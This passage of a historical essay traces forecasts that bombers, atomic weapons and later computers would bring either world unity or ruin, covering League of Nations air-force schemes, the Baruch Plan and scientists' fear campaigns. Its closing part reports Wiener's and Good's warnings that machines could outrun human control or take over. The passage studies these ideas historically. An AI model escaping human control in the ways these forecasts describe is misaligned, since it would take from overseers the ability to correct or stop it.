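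Others turned Baldwin's warning into a more balanced prediction. According to *Discussion in the House of Commons*, a press report of March 1933, Winston Churchill agreed with Baldwin that air power might end either war or civilisation, and complained that Baldwin had offered no solution. But Baldwin's speech never suggested that air power might end war, so either Churchill or the reporter added that possibility.

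People also used Baldwin's slogan to argue for opposite policies. Airminded's *It’s that quote again — II* (2019) describes a later debate in which Baldwin and the Labour opposition both accepted that the bomber would always get through. Baldwin concluded that Britain needed as many aircraft as its rivals, while Labour concluded that air armaments were futile. Air power theorists borrowed his words to promote the bomber as a war-winning weapon, according to a note to Baldwin's *The Air Threat* (1932) on the *Air & Space Forces Magazine* website.

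### An air force for the League of Nations

Another proposal was to take aircraft away from states and give them to the League of Nations, the association of states founded in 1920 to keep the peace. The proposal was based on technological internationalism, Zaidi's name for the belief that powerful machines both require world organisation and make it possible. Zaidi explains in *Technological Internationalism and World Order* that its supporters did not want to ban the bomber. They thought that an international air force could enforce peace and that international airlines would bind nations together through trade.

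David Davies, a Welsh industrialist and former Liberal MP, was the most persistent campaigner. Zaidi's chapter *Invention, Interdependence, and the Lag* describes the principle behind his plan, which Davies called the "differentiation of weapons". States would give up the newest weapons, above all aeroplanes and poison gas, and keep only the older ones, so that the world body could defeat any state that broke the peace. Davies wanted the world body's force to be stronger than any possible enemy, including the United States and the Soviet Union if they stayed outside the League. The force would have no right to intervene in a member's domestic affairs and would protect only the states that contributed to it.

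Philip Noel Baker, a former professor of international relations, published a detailed scheme for a League of Nations air force in 1934. As Holman summarises it, the League would recruit, equip and pay a single corps that owed allegiance to nobody else. A thousand aircraft would be enough for Europe at first, at a cost of no more than £20 million a year, a fifth of what European states were spending on their own air forces. Airmen would come from all over Europe, probably by quota. The chief of staff would come from a small country such as Sweden or the Netherlands, because the great powers would not trust one another's officers. The bases would also be in smaller countries, so that no powerful government could seize them.

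Noel Baker gave this force fighters but no bombers, although he believed that fighters could not stop a bombing raid. He reasoned that once states had disbanded their air forces, an aggressor would have only converted airliners, which good fighters could catch. The League's aircraft could also attack the airfields the airliners flew from. His scheme still relied on bombing civilians as a last resort. If the raids continued, he expected the League to mobilise other countries' civil aircraft and bomb the aggressor's cities until it stopped attacking.

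Because airliners could become bombers, most planners wanted to internationalise the airlines as well. A committee whose secretary was the journalist Jonathan Griffin proposed a corporation, World Airways, that would own every aircraft and aerodrome in the world. Transport ministers would supervise it, and no country could supply more than 10 per cent of its staff. Post offices would sell its shares to the public, and the corporation could not insure its aircraft against war, so that ordinary shareholders would lose money if a war broke out anywhere. The member states could vote by a two-thirds majority to use its fleet against an aggressor.

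By 1937 it was clear that Germany and Italy would not join any such scheme, and L. E. O. Charlton, a retired air commodore and socialist, planned for a world in which some states kept their bombers. His force would have about 3,000 aircraft, a third more than the largest national air force, and men of all nationalities would serve in the same units. His book ends with a story in which this force answers an Italian attack on Egypt by bombing Italy's ports and dams. The Italian public panics, the war stops and "a reign of universal peace" follows. Charlton was making the superweapon argument, except that he expected peace to come from bombing rather than from the prospect of it.

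Supporters called this policing. Clement Attlee, then Labour's deputy leader, thought the force could also keep order "on the borders of civilisation", as the Royal Air Force was already doing in Iraq. Zaidi argues that internationalists hoped to apply such colonial methods in Europe, and that legal language let them describe bombing as something other than war. The pacifist Helena Swanwick marvelled at the time that mild-mannered people could speak of air bombardment as the "technical means of enforcing a unanimous decision".

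Historians disagree about what made the idea popular. Holman attributes it to liberal faith in international law and fear of the knock-out blow, and finds that support rose and fell with them. In the chapter *The Shape of Things to Come* (2021), Zaidi argues that the proposals also reflected national enthusiasm for aviation and confidence in British air power. Fear explains why people wanted to stop other countries from using airliners as bombers, but it less easily explains why they admired the bomber enough to want to govern the world with it.

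### Who would run the machines

These plans gave a great deal of authority to people who understood aircraft. Zaidi observes that internationalists "promoted themselves as experts with scientific solutions". They reasoned that aircraft had made the old diplomacy obsolete, so the world needed a new kind of expert to manage them. Predictions that aviation would save or destroy civilisation strengthened the case for putting these experts in charge instead of diplomats. Baldwin went further than most. He thought that only countries with air forces and an "air sense" were qualified to express a view on controlling civil aviation, which excluded many of the countries that might be bombed.

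An air force needs airmen, and nothing here suggests that the planners were insincere. Charlton gave up his own scheme when he decided that there was no time left for it. But knowing how aircraft work does not by itself qualify someone to decide when the League should bomb a country, which is a political judgement. The same reasoning could easily favour another group. Tom Wintringham, a communist and former aircraft engine fitter, thought that the working class need not fear aircraft because workers built and maintained them.

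### Why the plans failed

The chief obstacle to a shared air force was sovereignty. J. M. Spaight, a lawyer at the Air Ministry, argued that no nation would let the League decide questions of war and peace, and that Europe would have to become a federation before it could share an air force. Noel Baker's scheme would work only if the great powers first gave up their own aircraft and trusted the League to protect them, and states that trusted each other that much would hardly have needed the scheme.

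Other critics thought the force would be useless or dangerous even if states agreed to it. Swanwick pointed out that a knock-out blow would come without warning, so the League's airmen could perhaps only "devastate the aggressor country and its inhabitants" afterwards. A state that expected the League to rule against it might attack early. H. N. Brailsford, a left-wing journalist, favoured an international police force in a socialist federation, but feared that the existing League would use one to create a "stifling international despotism".

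France, Spain and other governments submitted plans for international control of aviation to the Geneva disarmament conference of 1932 and 1933, and Labour promised an international air police in its 1935 manifesto. But the League failed in one crisis after another, and after the Munich agreement of 1938 Charlton wrote that Britain had to rearm. In 1940 Wells was still warning that unless people ended air war, "air war will put an end to mankind". George Orwell replied that sensible people had agreed with Wells for decades. He wrote that "the whole question is how we are to get" world control of the air, since none of the great military powers would submit to it.

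The idea revived during the war in both Britain and the United States. Ely Culbertson, a celebrity bridge player, was the most widely read American planner. His *Total Peace* (1943) classified weapons much as Davies had. He proposed a world police force that would combine national contingents of fixed size with an international corps drawn from the smaller countries, so that no single power could overwhelm the rest.

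At a conference in Chicago in November 1944, Australia and New Zealand proposed a world authority that would own the civil aircraft on the main international routes. The Southland Times' *Control of Civil Aviation* (1944) called the idea idealistic and noted that both countries were weak in the air and had most to gain. It also argued that no world policy could succeed without the Soviet Union, which was absent. According to an American discussion of post-war air policy on the American Historical Association's website, the underlying conflict was that almost every country wanted to fly its airlines over other countries while restricting flights over its own. The delegates confirmed that each state controls its own airspace, and they founded an organisation that sets common standards but owns no airliners.

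Zaidi follows the proposal for an international air force as far as Article 45 of the United Nations Charter, under which members were to keep national air contingents ready for joint action. These would have been national forces on loan, much less than Noel Baker's single corps, and the Cold War kept even these from being set up. After August 1945 the campaigners transferred their plans to atomic energy.

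### What the bombers did

The most extreme forecasts of bombing proved wrong about Britain in the Second World War. In 1937 British planners expected a sixty-day air attack to kill about 600,000 people, an estimate that relied heavily on casualties per ton of bombs from a few raids in the First World War. The Blitz, the German bombing campaign from September 1940 to May 1941, killed about 43,000 civilians. Bombs, missiles and shells killed about 60,000 civilians in Britain during the whole war, and the country did not collapse.

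Precautions account for part of the difference. The government had evacuated children and built shelters, partly because it believed the forecasts. It had also paid for radar, which undermined Baldwin's geometric argument because controllers on the ground could direct fighters towards bombers that the pilots couldn't yet see. In daylight, this helped the Royal Air Force win the Battle of Britain. But for most of the Blitz, bombers usually got through at night.

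Later raids came much closer to what people had feared. Allied bombing killed roughly 40,000 people in Hamburg in the summer of 1943 and about 25,000 in Dresden in February 1945. Estimates of the deaths across Germany range from about 350,000 to 600,000. In Tokyo, American incendiaries killed perhaps 100,000 people in one night in March 1945. Groves had been right that aircraft could destroy cities, but Germany fought on until armies occupied it. Wells's forecast that air war would be hugely destructive and settle little fits Germany better, although European civilisation survived. Japan is harder to classify because it surrendered without an invasion, after months of firebombing, a naval blockade, two atomic bombs and a Soviet declaration of war.

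Groves and Baldwin had both expected gas attacks as well. Britain and Germany held large stocks of gas, but neither dropped it on the other's cities. Their restraint with such a horrible weapon is the war's best evidence for the premise Nobel needed, though horror was probably not the main reason for it. Each side knew that the other could retaliate with gas, and both were willing to burn cities with incendiaries.

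## How did the atomic bomb become a choice between world government and ruin?

In August 1945, campaigners for world order turned from aircraft to atomic energy. Much of their argument had already appeared in a 1914 novel by H. G. Wells, in which atomic bombs destroy the great cities and shock the survivors into forming a world state. Wells took his science and much of his wording from the chemist Frederick Soddy.

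### Soddy's lost race

Soddy and the physicist Ernest Rutherford worked out in 1902 and 1903 that radioactive elements release energy as they slowly turn into other elements. Soddy's public lectures on this in Glasgow became a book, *The Interpretation of Radium* (Soddy, 1909). In the last chapter he describes a bottle holding about a pound of uranium oxide, worth about £1, and calculates that it contains as much energy as nine hundred tons of coal. The uranium would take billions of years to release this energy. To release it faster, scientists would have to change one element into another at will, as the alchemists had hoped to, and Soddy admitted that they had "no hint of how even to begin the quest".

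He then speculated, which he thought "interesting and harmless", that the legends of the philosopher's stone and the Fall of Man might be memories of a forgotten race that had learned to transmute matter. Such a race could thaw the poles and "make the whole world one smiling Garden of Eden". But "by a single mistake" it might also lose its mastery of Nature, and the world would have to build civilisation again.

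Soddy doesn't explain what the mistake was, and he never mentions war in this passage. Both the paradise and the disaster belong to an imagined past. He is simply hopeful about the future, and expects that people will one day control as much energy as they want. He had a practical reason to encourage such hopes, since he uses his foreword to ask the people of Glasgow to consider founding a permanent home for scientific research. Nuclear fission, which German chemists discovered in 1938, can release about as much energy from a pound of uranium as he promised.

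### Wells's atomic war

Wells dedicated *The World Set Free* (Wells, 1914) to Soddy's book and acknowledged that the novel owed "long passages" to its eleventh chapter. He gives them to a Professor Rufus, who lectures in Edinburgh with a similar bottle of uranium oxide, though Rufus puts its energy at only a hundred and sixty tons of coal. Rufus foresees "the whole world once more Eden", which moves Soddy's Eden from the distant past to the future. Wells left Soddy's single mistake out of the lecture and put a catastrophe into the plot instead. It happens because governments go on fighting each other after their weapons have become too powerful for war, a cause Soddy had not given.

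In the novel, a scientist named Holsten discovers in 1933 how to release atomic energy. He feels like "an imbecile who has presented a box full of loaded revolvers" to a nursery. He wonders whether a secret association of wise men should keep the discovery until the world is ready for it, but decides that if he burned his papers, somebody else would do the same work within twenty years. War comes in 1956. Airmen drop atomic bombs by hand, and the bombs keep erupting for days, like small volcanoes. With the great capitals in ruins, the surviving rulers meet at Brissago in Switzerland, where the King of England gives up his crown in favour of a world state. Atomic energy then provides the plenty that Rufus promised.

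In the story, the shock of atomic war makes the nations unite. Wells writes that nothing could have been more obvious before the war than that war was becoming impossible, but people did not see it "until the atomic bombs burst in their fumbling hands". In a 1921 preface, he had to explain why the First World War had produced no conference like the one at Brissago, only a "poor little League of (Allied) Nations". He still believed that separate sovereign states were no longer possible, but thought the disaster had been either not vast enough or not swift enough to cause the necessary moral shock. This explanation is hard to test, because if a disaster fails to unite the nations, one can always say it was too small.

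The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read the novel in 1932. The following year he thought of a nuclear chain reaction, and he later assigned his patent to the British Admiralty to keep the idea secret, as Holsten had considered doing with his discovery. By 1945 Szilard was one of the scientists asking governments to place atomic energy under international control, which meant that an international body, rather than separate states, would hold the technology, materials and facilities.

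### "The good news of damnation"

Before anyone had tested an atomic bomb, Henry Stimson, the American secretary of war, told a meeting that the project might mean "the doom of civilization" or "the perfection of civilization". He recorded the remark in a diary entry of 31 May 1945, which the magazine Inkstick quotes.

On 12 August, six days after the bombing of Hiroshima, Robert Hutchins spoke about the bomb on the radio. He was president of the University of Chicago, where scientists had built the first nuclear reactor. Hutchins suggested that the bomb might be "the good news of damnation", frightening people into Christian conduct and into the political steps that a world society needed. The historian Lawrence Wittner, in *Could the climate crisis be "The Good News of Damnation"?* (2020), explains that Hutchins took the phrase from the French writer Léon Bloy, who assumed that only the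 fear of hell would make people behave well. Hutchins said he had not had much hope for a world state before the bombing, but he now saw the bomb as both a reason to have one and a means of getting it.

Norman Cousins, the editor of the *Saturday Review of Literature*, reached a similar conclusion in "Modern Man Is Obsolete", an editorial published on 18 August. He argued that people had needed a world government long before Hiroshima but could no longer ignore the need. If they insisted on keeping separate nations, he wrote, they could instead destroy their machines and scientific knowledge and return to a primitive life, though he presumably did not expect anyone to choose this.

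J. Robert Oppenheimer warned on 16 October that the peoples of the world must unite or perish, as he accepted an army award on behalf of the Los Alamos laboratory. If warring nations added atomic bombs to their arsenals, he said, people would one day "curse the names of Los Alamos and Hiroshima". He was speaking to the people who had built the bombs, and he gave them a part in deciding whether their work would be seen as a triumph or a crime.

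In March 1946 the Federation of American Scientists published *One World or None*, a cheap paperback of essays by Oppenheimer, Szilard, Albert Einstein and others. The physicist Philip Morrison, who had inspected Hiroshima after the bombing, described what a similar bomb would do to Manhattan. *The Natural Business of a Scientist* (Drueding, 2004) calls the book the scientists' greatest educational effort. The book's title became the slogan of a large movement. By Wittner's figures, the United World Federalists, the biggest American group, had 46,775 members by mid-1949. Twenty state legislatures passed resolutions for world government, and 111 representatives and 21 senators sponsored a resolution to turn the United Nations into a world federation. Hutchins had meanwhile chaired a committee that drafted a world constitution, whose preamble declared that "the age of nations must end".

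### The argument, premise by premise

Slogans such as "unite or perish" compress a longer argument. Written out, the unite-or-perish argument has four premises:

1. Atomic weapons can destroy civilisation.
2. If separate states keep these weapons, they will sooner or later use them against each other on a large scale.
3. Only common rule over the states can prevent this.
4. Fear of destruction can lead the states to accept common rule in time.

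The conclusion is that nations should unite at once. The claims about the weapon, the rivalry of states and the need for common rule, if they are all true, show that the world needs a government but not that it can get one. That depends on the claim about fear, and without it the argument gives people reason to despair rather than act.

In 1945 the claim that atomic weapons could destroy civilisation was still a forecast. One bomb had wrecked Hiroshima, but incendiaries had done comparable damage to Tokyo, and in mid-1946 the United States had only about nine atomic bombs. The forecast became far more plausible in the 1950s, when the United States and the Soviet Union were building hydrogen bombs, which could be a thousand times more powerful than the bombs of 1945.

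The scientists were right that other states would soon have the bomb. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need twenty years. Many scientists expected it to take about five, and it took four. Whether states would then use their bombs was harder to predict. Those who expected them to usually argued that armies had always used new weapons, but Britain and Germany had just fought a war without dropping gas on each other's cities.

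"Common rule" could mean very different things. A group of scientists at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the wartime project had produced uranium for the bomb, wanted a full world government. They asked 154 public figures, mostly American and British, for advice on founding one, and received more than a hundred replies. In their letter, which Inkstick reproduces in part, they argued that nations would have to give up the power to declare war and keep armies. Others wanted an international body to control only atomic energy. States would find this much easier to accept, but they could still go to war with ordinary weapons, and a state that was losing might then try to build a bomb. A world government would avoid this weakness only if it were strong enough to prevent civil war, and many people would reasonably fear one that strong.

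The argument also leaves open who should rule. James Burnham, an American writer and former follower of Leon Trotsky, accepted most of it and concluded in *The Struggle for the World* (Burnham, 1947) that the United States should lead a world order and keep the bomb to itself. Bertrand Russell, who had long expected world government to come by force, suggested more than once in the late 1940s that the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war if it refused international control. Hutchins had neither proposal in mind, but anyone who believes that the only alternative to world government is the end of civilisation will find it hard to rule out threats.

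### Can fear create a government?

Some Christian writers attacked the claim about fear almost immediately. In *World Government vs. World Community* (1946, republished in 2021), Richard Fagley criticised demands to turn the United Nations quickly into a world government. He recalled a passage from the debates over the American constitution that described the union as a compromise between the "dissimilar interests and inclinations" of thirteen states. He thought designers of world constitutions were neglecting such differences.

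The best-known critic was Reinhold Niebuhr, a Protestant theologian whose views on foreign policy many American liberals followed. In an early essay, *The Atomic Issue* (Niebuhr, republished in 2020), he argued that the division of the world between two great powers made the problem worse. An international authority could control ten nations of fairly equal strength more easily than two giants, because no constitution could create enough power to restrain both. The two powers also distrusted each other too much to begin setting up such an authority. The ethicist Robin Lovin's *Grand Illusions and Modest Proposal* quotes another article, in which Niebuhr wrote that America had to perform many creative acts that were "more immediate and modest" than supporting world government, but also more difficult.

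Niebuhr made his full case against world government in "The Illusion of World Government", published in *Foreign Affairs* in April 1949. He criticized supporters for assuming that people could create a world government because it was desirable. He argued that governments cannot create communities and depend on existing ones, with habits of trust and some shared idea of justice. A government without these has to rule by force. He rejected the American constitution as a precedent because the colonies had already become a community by fighting a common enemy. He could find no case of peoples who had formed a community because they feared each other.

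Supporters of world government had already answered objections of this kind, mostly by arguing that time was short. The Oak Ridge group recognised that states would be unwilling to give up their sovereignty, but believed that the world could not wait for trust to develop first. This answer misses Niebuhr's point that needing a world government, however urgently, would not be enough to produce one.

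Eugene Rabinowitch, the editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, also had a more constructive answer. He thought that science already had its own international traditions, and that open exchange between scientists could help build trust between countries. A wider community might grow from the one scientists already had, but they were few and depended on governments for their laboratories. Secrecy soon cut many of them off from their colleagues abroad.

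Niebuhr's argument from history also doesn't prove that something is impossible, because it relies on a lack of precedent, and no earlier peoples had faced nuclear weapons. His point about enemies seems stronger. Fear of atomic war in general was a reason for Americans to support international control, but those who feared Soviet bombs in particular had a reason to build more of their own.

The dispute was partly about timing. Realists held that states act mainly from self-interest, but *The (classical) Realist vision of global reform* (Scheuerman, 2010) shows that Niebuhr and several other realists also considered a world state a desirable long-term goal, as long as reformers could build a society across national borders to support it.

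The hydrogen bomb made waiting harder to defend. The historian Campbell Craig argues that the bomb destroyed the basis of Niebuhr's realism, because if conflict between states never ends, it will eventually become a nuclear war. Hamish Stirling disagrees in *Reinhold Niebuhr and the Nuclear Dilemma* (2020). He points out that Niebuhr expected self-interested states to find common interests, and that avoiding annihilation was an obvious one. Niebuhr's favourite example was the end of Europe's religious wars, when rulers who still thought each other heretics agreed not to interfere in each other's lands. If Stirling is right, fear could still support Niebuhr's argument, since it might make enemies careful without uniting them under one government.

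### Two plans and a deadlock

While the campaigners argued about world government, officials in Washington worked on a narrower plan. A committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, asked five consultants to design a system of international control. Their leader was David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public body that built dams and sold electricity. Oppenheimer supplied most of the physics. The State Department published their report in March 1946.

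The Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority own the world's uranium mines and operate all the dangerous plants, much as an earlier scheme would have given every airliner to a single world corporation. Nations could keep safer activities, such as medical research. The report rejected the more obvious solution, a ban on atomic bombs checked by inspectors, because nations would still mine uranium and run reactors for power, and the same plants could produce material for bombs. Inspectors would have to watch every plant and guess its owners' intentions.

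Enforcement would then be much simpler. An inspector who found a country running its own uranium mine would not have to prove that it wanted a bomb, because the mine would break the rules. The authority would also spread its plants around the world. If a government seized the plants on its territory, there would still be plants in other countries, and those countries would have about a year to respond before the offender could build up a supply of bombs, though the consultants said little about punishment. They wanted the authority to do research as well as policing, so that it would attract good scientists and know as much as anyone who tried to cheat.

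President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present an American plan to the United Nations. On 14 June 1946 Baruch told the delegates that they had to choose between "the quick and the dead", between world peace and world destruction. He kept the idea of an international authority but weakened the requirement that it own the mines. He added swift and certain punishment for violators, and insisted that the permanent members of the Security Council be unable to veto it. Under the plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the system was working.

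Acheson and Lilienthal disliked the changes. They thought abolishing the veto would achieve little, because punishing a great power meant going to war with it, whatever the voting rules were. Baruch replied that a treaty without penalties was worthless. Both sides had a point. The plan could warn states that a great power was cheating but could not safely make that power stop, a weakness shared by any plan short of world government.

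Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed reversing Baruch's order, so that states would disarm first and discuss control afterwards. They would promise not to make or use atomic bombs, and would destroy existing ones within three months. The Americans would have had to disarm on the strength of a promise, whereas under Baruch's plan the Soviet Union would have had to admit foreign inspectors and give up its own bomb project while the Americans still had bombs. The Soviet government also expected the United States and its friends to hold a majority in any international authority. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not take effect without Soviet agreement. The talks continued for another couple of years and failed.

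*International Control of Atomic Energy* (Oppenheimer, 1948) called Soviet non-cooperation "a most essential part" of the explanation, but argued that Americans should not stop there, since the matter was so important to their own interests. Historians still disagree about whether more flexible American terms would have made a difference. Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and the United States tested two of its own at Bikini atoll in July 1946, during the negotiations. Baruch had offered a choice between peace and destruction, but both governments saw a third option, which they preferred to the terms on offer. They could have bombs and hope that the other side would be afraid to attack.

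### The campaign of fear

In *Fallout* (1998), Paul Boyer describes a deliberate campaign by scientists to intensify the fear that followed Hiroshima. One veteran of the bomb project said that only "the preaching of doom" would rally people behind outlawing atomic weapons. The office manager of the Atomic Scientists of Chicago advised a speaker to "scare them a little" and, incidentally, to provide some science. In January 1946 the chemist Harold Urey, a Nobel laureate, began an article in *Collier's* magazine with "I write this to frighten you," and added that he was frightened himself.

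Radio programmes and magazines described imaginary attacks in detail. In a 1947 *Reader's Digest* article, radioactive mist leaves 389,101 New Yorkers dead or missing. One of the magazine's editors wrote to Oppenheimer for help with a similar piece, saying he wanted it as sensational as possible within the limits of facts "which are true or which could be true".

Boyer believes that the scientists acted from the highest motives. They thought international control was the only hope, and their frightening speeches invariably ended with a call to support it. Urey seems to have felt the fear he used to persuade others. But some contemporaries doubted that fear would work. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, preferred to stress what nations could achieve by cooperating. The New York minister Harry Emerson Fosdick preached that nobody was ever "frightened into real brotherhood or peace", and the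 critic Lewis Mumford thought the louder the scientists shouted, the less people heard them. Lilienthal, by 1947 chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, complained that Americans had lived for two years on "almost nothing else but horror stories".

After the first Soviet test in 1949, Truman approved work on the hydrogen bomb, and most Americans supported him. In January 1951 Rabinowitch, a prominent campaigner, decided that the campaign had been worse than a failure. He wrote that Americans were "half-educated" because they had learned how terrible the bomb was but not that diplomacy offered the best escape from it. In his view, scientists had tried to frighten people into being rational but had driven many of them to "abject fear or blind hatred".

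Boyer goes further and argues that the arms race and the anti-Soviet mood were rooted in the terror that the scientists had cultivated. This is probably too strong. He also mentions Soviet policy and American anti-communism as causes, and a Soviet bomb would have alarmed Americans even if Urey had written nothing. Nobody can compare the America of 1950 with one that had heard only Bohr's hopeful version. Still, the scientists' articles could convince a reader that the bomb was decisive, and if he distrusted the Soviet Union, he could sensibly conclude that his own country should have more bombs. Later research on whether frightening messages change behaviour has had to deal with the same difficulty.

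The campaign was more successful at home. In October 1945 the War Department backed a bill that the scientists thought would give the military control of atomic research. They organised against it, and in August 1946 Congress passed a law that put a civilian commission in charge. Drueding counts this as a political victory, while Boyer thinks the law created only "the appearance of civilian control". It also imposed strict secrecy, which hindered the scientific exchange that Rabinowitch wanted.

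By 1950 the scientists' movement had more or less shut down. Drueding blames much of this on the hunt for communists. Scientists with left-wing connections lost their security clearances, and a congressional committee pursued the physicist Edward Condon for years without finding him guilty of anything. The movement had claimed authority over atomic politics as well as atomic physics, and its opponents now described scientists with political opinions as a danger to the country. Under this pressure, the movement began telling members in memos to label their opinions as opinions and keep them separate from scientific facts. Oppenheimer later doubted the movement's claim to political authority, saying in 1965 that the physicists had had "the pride of thinking we knew what was good for man".

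### Lilienthal changes his mind

Lilienthal left the Atomic Energy Commission in 1950 and later returned to the subject in lectures at Princeton, published in 1963 as *Change, Hope, and the Bomb*. He wrote that the atom had bewitched people like himself. It had seemed so enormous that it must either destroy everybody or create a perfect world, and they had treated it as separate from the rest of human affairs. They had therefore looked for one grand solution, such as the plan that carried his name. He argued that the danger came from ordinary political conflicts, which had to be handled one at a time.

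He was equally critical of the hopes he had helped to spread for peaceful atomic energy. He thought he and others had wanted to believe that such a terrible discovery must also have some great benefit. By 1963 atomic power was a costly way to make electricity and had not brought about a new civilisation.

Lilienthal rejected the idea that the atom alone would decide mankind's future, for better or worse, though he did not claim that nuclear weapons were harmless. His change of mind carries some weight because he had seen the secret evidence and his reputation was tied to his earlier view. But he was writing less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war, and a reader could reasonably think that those who had predicted ruin were wrong only about the timing.

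### Neither united nor destroyed

States survived without forming a world government. They relied on deterrence, in which each side avoids attacking because the other could destroy it in return. This resembles Alfred Nobel's superweapon argument, except that Nobel expected horrified nations to disband their armies, and the nuclear powers kept theirs. States also negotiated limits on nuclear weapons. A 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and a 1968 treaty was meant to stop more countries from getting the bomb. The number of warheads worldwide rose to about 70,000 in the mid-1980s and has since fallen to roughly 12,000. Many wars have taken place since 1945, but nobody has used a nuclear weapon in them.

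Deterrence is the most common explanation for this. It explains why the United States and the Soviet Union were cautious with each other, but explains less well why the United States did not use the bomb in Vietnam, or the Soviet Union in Afghanistan, against enemies who had none. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that a taboo developed, and that leaders came to see nuclear weapons as something a civilised country doesn't use. John Mueller, also a political scientist, thinks that the bomb made little difference, because after two world wars the great powers already did not want a third.

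Wittner argues that protesters, many of whom had begun in the world government movement, pushed reluctant governments into treaties and away from nuclear war. If he is right, the warnings of 1945 helped to prevent what they predicted, though not in the way Hutchins expected. Protests did precede the test ban of 1963, when fallout from American and Soviet tests had alarmed the public. The effect of protest is harder to separate from other causes in the late 1980s and early 1990s, when the Cold War was ending anyway.

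Luck may also have helped prevent nuclear war. During the Cuban missile crisis, American warships dropped small explosive charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By several accounts its captain wanted to fire, and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it. If deterrence or a taboo has kept the peace, the unite-or-perish argument was wrong that only world government could prevent nuclear war. But if the world has mainly been lucky, eighty years without a nuclear attack are much weaker evidence against the argument.

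## How did predictions of salvation and extinction attach to AI?

While the nuclear powers were building hydrogen bombs, a few mathematicians began to make similar predictions about computers. They were thinking about machines that, unlike bombs, would make their own decisions, perhaps faster than anyone could check them.

Norbert Wiener, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In 1949 he drafted an article on the machine age for *The New York Times*, which did not print it. He ended the draft by saying that people can either be humble and "live a good life with the aid of the machines" or "be arrogant and die", as quoted in Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist*.

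Eleven years later, in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) explained how the harm might come about. He argued that a machine can act so quickly that its owner doesn't know when to switch it off until it is too late. A factory set to make as many bottles as possible could bankrupt its owner before he learned that nobody was buying them. A computer that directed a nuclear war would have to learn from war games, because learning from real nuclear wars would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules of the game differed from what the country wanted, the computer might win under those rules, but the country might not survive.

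Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer, replied that a machine "is not a genie" and that nothing comes out of it "which has not been put in". Samuel had written a checkers program, and Wiener had noted that such programs could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of practice. Samuel's reply doesn't answer the example of the bottle factory, which does exactly what its owner told it to. It works better against Wiener's other fear, that machines would come to dominate people as a clever Greek slave might have dominated a duller Roman master. A slave has his own wishes, and Wiener doesn't explain where a machine would get them.

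### The last invention

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the war, went further than Wiener in a lecture at IBM in December 1958. *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959) argued that a good enough machine, costing perhaps $100 million, could design a better one. An "explosion" would follow, and machines would take over all the problems of science and technology. Good thought this might lead to "a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled it. The important thing, he thought, was therefore to give them the aim of serving people.

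Good also expected the change to be sudden. He thought a mechanical brain would probably be of little use until it neared a "critical size", a term familiar from the atomic bomb, and that a great many excellent machines would soon follow. He therefore favoured research on ordinary computers, to lengthen the transition and give people time to adapt. He guessed that the first really useful artificial brain was 20 years away, give or take a factor of 1.5.

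By 1965 Good saw the matter as more urgent, and *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) begins by stating that the survival of man depends on building such a machine early. Good defined it as a machine that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could improve on itself, and it would be "the last invention that man need ever make". According to a Gizmodo article, people who quote this sentence nearly always leave out its ending, which adds the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition is hard to satisfy because a machine that would explain how to control it is already more or less under control.

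Good later changed his mind. In notes from 1998, which James Barrat describes in *Our Final Invention* (2013), Good recalled that during the Cold War he had written about "survival", and suspected that the word should now be "extinction". He thought international competition would mean that people could not stop the machines from taking over.

### Drexler's assemblers and Joy's alarm

The American engineer K. Eric Drexler made a similar forecast about nanotechnology, or building things atom by atom, in *Engines of Creation* (1986). He imagined assemblers, molecular machines that could make almost anything cheaply, including copies of themselves. They might cure nearly every disease. But if tough artificial bacteria escaped and multiplied, they could "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". Drexler also thought a state with assemblers could build a decisive military force very quickly.

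*Unbounding the Future*, a later book by Drexler and two colleagues, argued that nanotechnology made some futures very unlikely, such as a mid-twenty-first century of poverty or choking pollution. Nanotechnology also made it possible to devastate the world as thoroughly as a nuclear war would, according to the text on the Foresight Institute website. The book thus treated some of the ordinary bad futures that most people worried about as unlikely, but widened the range of extraordinary ones.

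Readers of a prediction that includes both benefits and dangers don't always notice both. Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, found *Engines of Creation* calming when he first read it, because he expected assemblers to eventually solve so many problems. When he reread it more than ten years later, he was dismayed at how little he remembered of its long section on dangers. By then he had met the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected people to become nearly immortal by merging with robots.

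Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics were more dangerous than nuclear weapons because their products could copy themselves, so that "one bot can become many". He also argued that a small group might misuse these technologies with knowledge alone, whereas nuclear weapons had required rare materials and large facilities. Joy thought the same small, sensible advances would produce both the benefits and the dangers, so people could not simply keep the good advances.

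Joy proposed relinquishment, which meant giving up the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He knew that the Baruch Plan had failed, and he thought nuclear technology had been easier to control in 1945, because governments could separate its military and commercial uses reasonably well and could detect tests. His main reason for hope was that the United States had given up biological weapons without conditions, and that a treaty banning them had followed in 1972. This precedent is weaker than he suggests, since the Soviet Union signed the treaty and then ran a huge secret biological weapons programme. The philosopher Max More, who welcomed radical technological change, called Joy's proposal unrealistic in *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000).

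### Why a middling outcome seemed unlikely

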